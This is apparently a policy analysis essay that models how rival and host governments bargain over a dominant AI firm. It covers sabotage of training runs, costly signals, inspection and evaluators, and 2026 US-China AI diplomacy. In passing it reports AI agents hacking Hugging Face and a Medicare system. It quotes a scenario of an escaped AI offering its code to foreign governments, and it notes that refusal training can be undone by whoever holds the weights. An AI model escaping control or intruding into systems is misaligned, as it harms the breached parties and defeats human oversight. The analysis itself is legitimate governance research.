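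The rival's own choice may also change *z*. A host that sees rivals racing may seize its best company in alarm. If *z* is 0.6 when the rival races and 0.3 when it helps, with *a* still at 0.2, racing is worth −5.68 and helping −4.96, so the rival should help. But helping can also make a takeover more likely, because a host that restrains a firm puts officials inside it and learns how its systems work. If *z* is 0.5 when the rival helps and 0.4 when it races, helping is worth −6.4 and racing −5.52, so the rival should race.

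Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of help. If foreign states help shut a system down, the host has less to take over, but if they help supervise it, the host keeps a working system and people who know how to run it. A Chinese official would have some reason to worry about the second outcome, because the June shutdown of Anthropic's models ended with the company promising the government early access and company staff for testing.

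For Beijing judging Anthropic in 2026, an *a* of 0.2 was almost certainly too low. Even as an independent company, Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, the kind of use Beijing feared most. With *a* at 0.6 and *z* at 0.3, *q* is 0.72, and even a large fall in *z* would not bring it under 0.5. For an American official judging a dominant Chinese firm, *a* might start higher still. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* treats Chinese firms as representing the state's interests, and anyone who agrees and sets *a* at 0.9 has little reason to think about *z*.

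### The host's choice

The host must also choose whether to restrain the firm or shelter it from regulators and foreign pressure. Let the rival's *q* be 0.3 if the host restrains the firm and 0.7 if the host shelters it, since a government that restrains its company seems less likely to be planning to use it. The rival's payoffs follow from the sums above, and the host's are again illustrative.

| | Rival helps | Rival races |
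|---|---|---|
| Host restrains | Host 4, rival −3.7 | Host 0, rival −5.3 |
| Host shelters | Host 3, rival −7.3 | Host 2, rival −5.7 |

The host does best when it removes the danger from its own firm without being overtaken, and worst when it holds its firm back and the rival uses the time to catch up. Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither government would gain by changing course alone. In one, the host restrains its firm and the rival helps. In the other, the host shelters its firm and the rival races. Both governments prefer the first, where the host's payoff is 4 rather than 2 and the rival's is −3.7 rather than −5.7, but they can easily end up in the second.

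Let *h* be the probability the host gives to the rival helping. Restraining is worth 4*h* to the host and sheltering is worth 3*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + *h*, so the host restrains only if *h* is above two-thirds. If it thinks the rival is as likely to help as to race, it shelters, because it expects 2.5 from sheltering and 2 from restraining. The rival is easier to persuade, since it helps if it thinks the host is more likely than not to restrain. The host's hesitation is therefore the larger obstacle, at least with these numbers.

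The two-thirds threshold depends on how badly the host fares if it restrains the firm while the rival races. A host with several good laboratories can restrain the leader and let the others continue, which might raise its payoff in that case from 0 to 1 and so lower the threshold to one-half. A host that waits until one firm is dominant loses this option, because no comparable laboratories are left.

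The better outcome also requires the host to fear the firm. If officials see it only as a national champion, they may assign a payoff of 5 to sheltering it while the rival holds back. Sheltering is then the host's better choice whatever the rival does, and a rival that knows this will race. A host can therefore be willing to cooperate with foreigners in general and still have no interest in this bargain.

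*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also treats the race between states to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather cooperate but each would rather race if the other does. Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even when it knows the other will hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would harm both states by an amount *C*, measured relative to the value of a safe win. The model also includes terms for how far one state leads the other and for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

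For two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1), and low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), their formulas give two thresholds for *C*, about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the thresholds, in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a state that expects losing to be bearable needs less fear of catastrophe to pause.

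In this game, the country that wins the race collects the prize. A host whose dominant firm is separate from its government might win the race but get very little of the prize, or end up among the losers. That should make the host more willing to pause, provided it notices in time. Roussel and colleagues list contests inside each country among their omissions, and the contest between a government and its leading company may be the most important of these.

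They also argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes polls, warnings from scientists, the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 and President Biden's October 2023 executive order. But official concern has not risen consistently, at least in Washington. President Trump rescinded Biden's order when he took office in 2025, dismissing its safeguards as "onerous".

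### Sabotage as a third option

A government that wants neither to help nor to race may attack the firm's systems instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the superpowers will do this, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A very powerful system endangers a state's rivals if the state keeps control of it, and everyone if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project first, and a state that knows this should not bid for dominance.

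Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write mostly about bids by states, but they describe companies as already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects", and their reasoning applies whoever owns the data centre. A company may also be an easier target than a state, since they think one undisclosed flaw in an office chat program or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Attackers could tamper with training runs, and the developers might never know because the results are unpredictable even without interference. Burying the largest data centres would make them take three to five times as long to build, and insiders could still sabotage them.

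On this view, the rival's beliefs about the firm matter much less than the host's ability to control it. The −1 in the rival's table applies only if the host, once helped, succeeds in restraining a separate firm. If a failed attempt leaves the rival at −8, even a rival certain that the firm was separate (*q* = 0) would need the host's chance of success to be above three-sevenths, about 43%, to prefer helping to racing. A foreign government could believe that the firm was separate, as the host hoped, but conclude that the host was too weak to restrain it and decide to disable the firm itself.

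A rival government's main reason not to sabotage the firm is the risk of war. We assume that sabotage is worth −3 to the rival if the host does not retaliate with force, whichever kind of firm it is, and −50 if a war follows. Racing was worth −5.7 at *q* = 0.7, so sabotage is better only if the chance of war is below about 6%. The host's attitude to its firm also matters, because a government frightened of its own company might not retaliate against a foreign cyberattack on it, or might even ask for one. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests measures to stabilize the standoff, including a joint off-switch, which is close to what a rival's help would look like in practice.

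Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine one of them going to war over what looks like harmless research. They add that a government might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

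Other critics question whether the standoff could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that it requires security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for foreign states to get in. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to make any such regime temporary, and think it could plausibly end in escalation. They also note that an open race raises the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence would at least buy time for safety research.

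*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains formally why fear of disaster alone won't produce restraint with general AI as it did with nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. With π at 0.1 and *I* at 1, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 raises the required prize from 910 to 1,810, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. A state that holds back from building general AI has no such protection, because its rival will dominate it if the rival succeeds, and it will suffer the disaster anyway if the rival loses control.

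That result holds only if nobody can interrupt the leader. Sabotage would supply the missing deterrent. The two papers share much of their reasoning but reach different conclusions because they disagree about whether a foreign state could find a leading firm's crucial training run and break it without starting a war. A state could probably at least find the run if the firm trains its models in a few enormous data centres.

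### Rivalry as a reason to leave the firm alone

The usual argument in Washington about AI and China is that the host should shelter its AI firms. Senator Ted Cruz has said that America will beat China if it can "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state-level AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal rules to override those laws. Gilad Abiri collects these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the belief behind them the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that a country should give up safety rules now in order to win and deal with the consequences later.

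The argument is older than today's AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In August 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, he was still stressing the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

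China has made similar moves. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master advanced chips and basic software, and China's final 2023 rules for generative AI left out a draft requirement that companies get a licence in advance. Abiri notes that Chinese officials kept strict controls over content, so they gave up less than the word "deregulation" suggests.

The American argument can rest on either of two claims, and politicians rarely say which they mean. The first is that *h* is close to zero, because China will race whatever the United States does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this claim against a proposed ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote its warning that a ban by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and its example of Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with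 more than $53 billion of investment. The second claim is that leading is worth so much that the host should shelter its firm even if the rival would hold back. Because this claim concerns the host's payoffs, evidence that Beijing was willing to help would answer the first claim but not the second.

Abiri disputes both by attacking three assumptions that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow companies down, and that winning the race makes a country safer. He reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, and that hurrying spreads dangerous abilities to enemies and makes a loss of control more likely.

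His evidence fits the AI industry of early 2025 better than it fits a dominant firm. A firm is dominant only if nobody can close its lead, so if leads always vanished within months, the host would have no such firm to worry about. His case that rules do little harm doesn't apply well to a dominant firm either. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, which aims to change how companies produce things, while restraining a dominant firm aims to slow it down. Only his safety argument still holds. A host that shelters a firm it can't control has won a race on the firm's behalf, and whether the host is safer depends on what the firm does next.

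Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials may be setting *h* too low and sheltering their companies as a result, which could give Beijing a reason to race. But even if China isn't racing, it might not help. Its leaders could stay out of the race while still buying and building every chip they can and refusing to share anything with Washington.

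The agreement among these critics is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the papers by Rendall and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues.

### What the numbers leave out

The model's largest simplification is that the firm does nothing. A real company would lobby, move its systems abroad, or bargain. A foreign government could also approach the company directly and ask for access, protection or a share of the profits. Suppose such a private deal is worth 0 to the rival if the firm is separate and −12 if the firm is an arm of the host, because the rival would have let its enemy's systems into its own networks. The deal beats helping whenever *q* is below one-third. So the governments most convinced of the firm's independence, which a host would count on for help, may prefer to bargain secretly with the firm.

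The Chinese think tank that asked Anthropic for Mythos may have been attempting a small version of this. Rendall and colleagues quote a more extreme scenario, in which an AI system that has escaped its makers sends its code to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". If a host suspects its rival of seeking a deal, it has a reason to take over the firm quickly, which raises *z* for everyone else.

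The model also assumes that the host welcomes foreign help. Chinese intelligence officers might know that an American firm was hiding a dangerous system because they had hacked its servers. Warning Washington would reveal the break-in, and American officials would wonder whether the warning was a trick to cripple the country's best company. If distrust lowers the host's payoff from 4 to 3.2 when it restrains the firm with foreign help, the host must be about 91% sure of that help before it will restrain the firm. If the payoff falls below 3, the host will not restrain the firm even if it is certain of help.

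In the game, both governments choose once, at the same time. Roussel and colleagues list the same limitation in their game, along with the lack of any option between racing and pausing. Real governments can start with a small step, such as a shared list of incidents, and see how the other side uses it before they risk more. This probably makes cooperation easier than the two-thirds figure implies, if a firm's lead grows slowly enough to allow several rounds. If the lead opens up within a few months, a single choice is more realistic.

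Adding rivals can make the host either more or less likely to restrain its firm. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain. If the host needs help from every rival, and each decides independently, two rivals must each be about 82% likely to help before the host restrains its firm, and four must each be about 90% likely. If help from any one rival is enough, the thresholds fall to 42% for two rivals and 24% for four. Which calculation applies depends on what the host needs. To keep the firm from moving its data centres abroad, it needs the cooperation of every country that might take them, but to learn what the firm is hiding, it may need only one good foreign intelligence service.

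Real governments also don't decide independently. Britain and Canada would probably choose together, and both would look at what Washington was doing before they looked at the firm. An American president might then have several allies helping while China still raced, an outcome somewhere between the 4 and the 0. He would have to judge whether the allies' help was worth more than the time China gained.

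## What could change a foreign government's reading

Governments that watch Washington first may change their view of the firm because of something Washington does. A statement that the company is independent would achieve little, since a host that planned to use the company's systems would say the same. Governments learn more from a *costly signal*, an act that shows intent because a government or firm with other intentions would be unwilling to do it.

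Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that, if AI gave it overwhelming power, it would not use that power to end their independence. Building on work by the political scientist Kai Quek, they describe four kinds of costly signal. A rival facing a dominant firm also wants to know whether the state could use the firm's power at all. The same signals can help answer that, though they work differently when a company sends them.

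### Four kinds of costly signal

*Tying hands* means arranging to suffer consequences for breaking a promise. A president might publicly vow never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish him if he did. A firm can do something similar by announcing which military work it will refuse. If Anthropic now accepted the uses it rejected in February 2026, it would probably lose some of the staff and customers who admired the refusal. But the firm's promise binds only the firm. If the government compelled it to build a weapon, customers would blame the government. Patell and Guest doubt that a state's own promise would hold for long either. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a country that dominates the world doesn't much need other countries' goodwill.

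*Sunk costs* are costs that the signaller bears upfront and cannot recover, whatever it does later. A host incurs one when it cancels its contracts with its best AI company. Patell and Guest show why this fails to separate sincere hosts from insincere ones, even though a sincere host should be more willing to bear the cost. Any host on its way to dominance wants to avoid a preventive attack, and a host that means to exploit its dominance wants this most, because it has more to gain from getting there. It will therefore accept the same loss and wait. The signal works better for a company. A firm whose main aim was to be the Pentagon's favourite supplier would hardly have given up the Pentagon's business, so Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of what its managers wanted, though not of what Washington would do.

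*Instalment costs* are also incurred whatever the signaller does, but they fall due later. Quek gives the example of a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A host could pay for a permanent office of foreign inspectors, or a firm could run its systems in expensive data centres in a neutral country. In Patell and Guest's model, instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. In practice, though, a host can stop paying, and the inspectors' departure would warn a rival.

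*Reducible costs* are costs that the signaller pays up front and can recover by behaving as it promised. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its promise. Their best candidate is AI chips, many of which the United States could house in a country it does not control and use remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. A dominant firm could likewise keep half its computing power in, say, Switzerland, under a contract that lets the Swiss switch it off if its host nation takes over the firm.

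A powerful host might take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack two countries at once. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a host that AI had made much richer. Chips abroad would also make a dangerous firm harder for its host to shut down, as would the contracts that Anton Leicht recommends to middle powers.

In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands and reducible costs can both work, but only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive host would gain by breaking its promise. If the gain is 500, a penalty of 400 is too small. When the penalty is large enough, aggressive and restrained hosts behave alike, so the rival usually can't tell which kind it faces. The exception is an aggressive host that would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, which would reveal itself by refusing to send the signal. A foreign analyst should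 therefore focus less on whether today's officials are sincere and more on what penalty a dishonest successor would face for breaking their promise.

### When the leaders may change

A government that is restrained now may not stay restrained once it gains overwhelming power, because elections bring in new people and power can change the people already there. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained host turns aggressive in the meantime, *c* the rival's loss from a preventive war, and *V* its loss if the host later exploits its advantage. The rival's expected loss is *pV* if it holds back and *c* if it attacks, so it holds back only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*.

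With *c* = 10 and *V* = 100, the limit is 10%. If *p* is 5%, the rival loses 5 on average by holding back, so it waits. If *p* is 20%, it loses 20 on average, so it attacks, even though it believes the host's present leaders are honest. Suppose the chance of a turn is 4% a year. A rival that expects the host to become dominant in two years faces a *p* of about 8% and waits. If it expects dominance in three years, *p* is about 11.5% and it attacks, unless it thinks it can use the extra year to catch up.

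The formula assumes that an attack would work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the host, the limit would double to 20%, because the rival would often fight a war and still face the danger. The formula also assumes that a host that turns aggressive will break its promise. A penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive government would remove the problem, but nobody knows how to create one.

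A firm that is separate from its host government gives a rival state further protection, because an aggressive government would also have to take control of the firm. Suppose the chance of an aggressive government is 20% and the chance that it could then take over the firm is 40%. The rival faces a danger of 8%, which is below the level at which it would attack. But an aggressive government would try harder than a restrained one. If it would succeed 80% of the time, the danger is 16%, and the rival attacks. The rival therefore has to consider how the firm would fare against the worst government it might plausibly face.

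The model leaves out that leaders can also change for the better. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A rival that expected people with her views to take power soon would have a reason to wait.

### Why proof of restraint is also proof of control

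The most convincing way for Washington to show Beijing that it can hold back a dominant firm is to order a system shut down, send officials into the data centres and publish what they find. A Chinese analyst would then know that American officials can enter the firm, that the firm obeys them, and that some of them now understand how its systems work. Those officials could later switch the systems back on for their own purposes.

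In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. That same month, the press reported that the company had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumes that the targets were China and Iran. A Chinese official who had hoped Washington would restrain its companies could see the US government restraining Anthropic while also using the company's help.

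If the host showed that it had no hold over the firm, perhaps by losing every case in court, a frightened rival might decide to sabotage the firm. The host has to show that it can stop the firm but can't direct it. A useful measure would therefore strengthen the host's power to stop the firm, or weaken its power to direct it, in a way that foreigners can check.

### Auditors, evaluators, inspectors and laws

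Outside auditors give the host government almost no new control over a firm, because they report to the firm's board or to the public. The White House Accord asks companies to appoint an outside auditor. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor examines only what the contract covers, and an American auditor has to obey American secrecy laws. Beijing would learn something only if the auditor published its reports and had a reputation to lose.

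Embedded evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. They can watch a system during training, so they are more likely than a visiting auditor to notice one that the company is hiding. As long as they don't report to officials in secret, the host government gets earlier warning of danger without learning to run the systems itself. But they could not answer a rival's main question, which is how the host government uses the systems. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its copies of Claude, and evaluators inside Anthropic would not see it either.

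A rival could check the results for itself only if it took part in the inspection. Inspectors would have to establish that the systems they know about can't or won't be used against the rival, and that no others exist. Patell and Guest think both would be very difficult. The inspection methods are new, the developers have secrets to protect, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

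Inspectors of an AI firm could check a narrow question, such as whether a particular data centre had stopped a training run, more easily than a broad one, such as whether a system would ever take part in an attack. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a weapon's lock would be harder to fool if it only had to work out where the weapon is than if it had to judge who attacked first. But Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. If Washington forced it to admit them, that would clearly show that the government can direct the firm. Inspectors from a country that both sides trust might be more acceptable, if such a country exists.

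Legal limits on the state best avoid this difficulty because they give officials no new power over the firm. Congress could bar the government from using the Defense Production Act to make a developer build or alter an AI system, and could let the company sue if the government tried. It could also require a vote before any attack that AI systems carry out. The Pentagon wants its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so narrowing what is lawful would affect every supplier at once.

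Foreign governments would have reason to look for loopholes, and Patell and Guest list several. Presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 without prior approval from Congress. A 2014 reform bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI cyberattack might involve no soldiers and last an hour. A president can sometimes tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action, or tell Congress late. Beijing also can't be sure that American judges would enforce a limit in wartime, since one court has already deferred to the Pentagon in a case involving Anthropic.

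Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, so that the model refuses to help violate it. This would now carry a legal risk for an American firm, because the appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because of how it trains Claude. A company that trained its models to reassure Beijing might give the Pentagon grounds to stop buying them.

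| Measure | Host's power to stop the firm | Host's power to direct it | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Slightly stronger | Little change | Only from published reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Stronger, through early warning | Little change, unless they answer to officials | Only by trusting the evaluators |
| Foreign or joint inspection | Stronger | Little change, unless the host has to force the firm to comply | Yes, on narrow questions |
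| Legal limits on state use | No change | Weaker | The law, but not secret practice |
| Refusals trained into the model | No change | Weaker, until somebody retrains it | Hardly |

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being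 Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The letter was a weak signal because it committed no company to slow down. It did show that people at fiercely competitive companies wanted something other than the race their government was promoting, which supports the separate-actor reading. But the signatories were asking Washington to help create a mechanism for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab has reason to keep going whatever the others do. If the host government is the only one that can hold them all to a slowdown, a slowdown will tie them more closely to it. The word "international" in the letter therefore matters, because other governments would worry less about a mechanism that they could also inspect.

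Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. The evaluators had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

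Admitting outsiders permanently is an instalment cost, one that continues over time, and Anthropic is bearing it. Critics at home still doubted the company's motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A Chinese official could add that a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

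His plan also kept the chip controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he paired them with stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. In November he still supported "holding the line on export controls". The evaluators can tell Beijing something about whether Anthropic's models are safe, but the chip controls show that Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead. In its public reply, Beijing accused him of fearmongering and focused on China.

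Amodei has a serious argument for combining the controls with evaluators. Washington will restrain its companies more readily if China can't overtake them in the meantime, and the controls make overtaking harder. In the game between host and rival, the controls would raise the host's payoff when it restrains the firm and the rival races anyway, so the host would need less trust to act. But they also give Beijing a reason to think that the firm's power will be turned against it, and if that belief becomes strong enough, Beijing stops helping. Evaluators alone would probably worry Beijing less, but then Washington might not agree to slow down.

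### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents and a dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials from both countries had discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade consultations that China Daily called candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

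It is unclear whether the dialogue had held its own session by November. Early that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had established it. He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, when Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. The two countries had moved faster on trade, and their new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

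The incident channel could affect how governments see AI firms more than anything else announced in 2026, because it might work in the hours when a victim has to decide whom to blame. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could call at once, say that it had not ordered the break-in, and explain how it was stopping the agent. Beijing might not believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Company logs or an arrest would be harder to fake. Repeated honest calls would also give Washington a reputation for honesty that it could lose by lying, which is a weak form of "tying hands".

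However, Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the Medicare breach. The channel would need a law requiring companies to report such incidents to the government within hours. That law would also show Beijing how closely Washington can watch American companies, but it would give officials no say over what those companies build.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so it is little more than what Patell and Guest would call cheap talk. A promise that an American officer will always make the decision also does nothing to reassure a government that fears the officer, and it assumes that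 he will have the systems at his disposal. The agreement covers a state's use of AI as a weapon, not companies that might act without an officer's orders.

Patell and Guest see some value in regular meetings. Officials who talk often can renew their assurances, notice when the other side has stopped believing them, and negotiate something firmer. Trump and Xi had already met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. But they still disagreed about chips, and Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His term ends in January 2029, and a Chinese planner who expects a dominant firm to emerge after that will want an assurance that doesn't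 depend on him.
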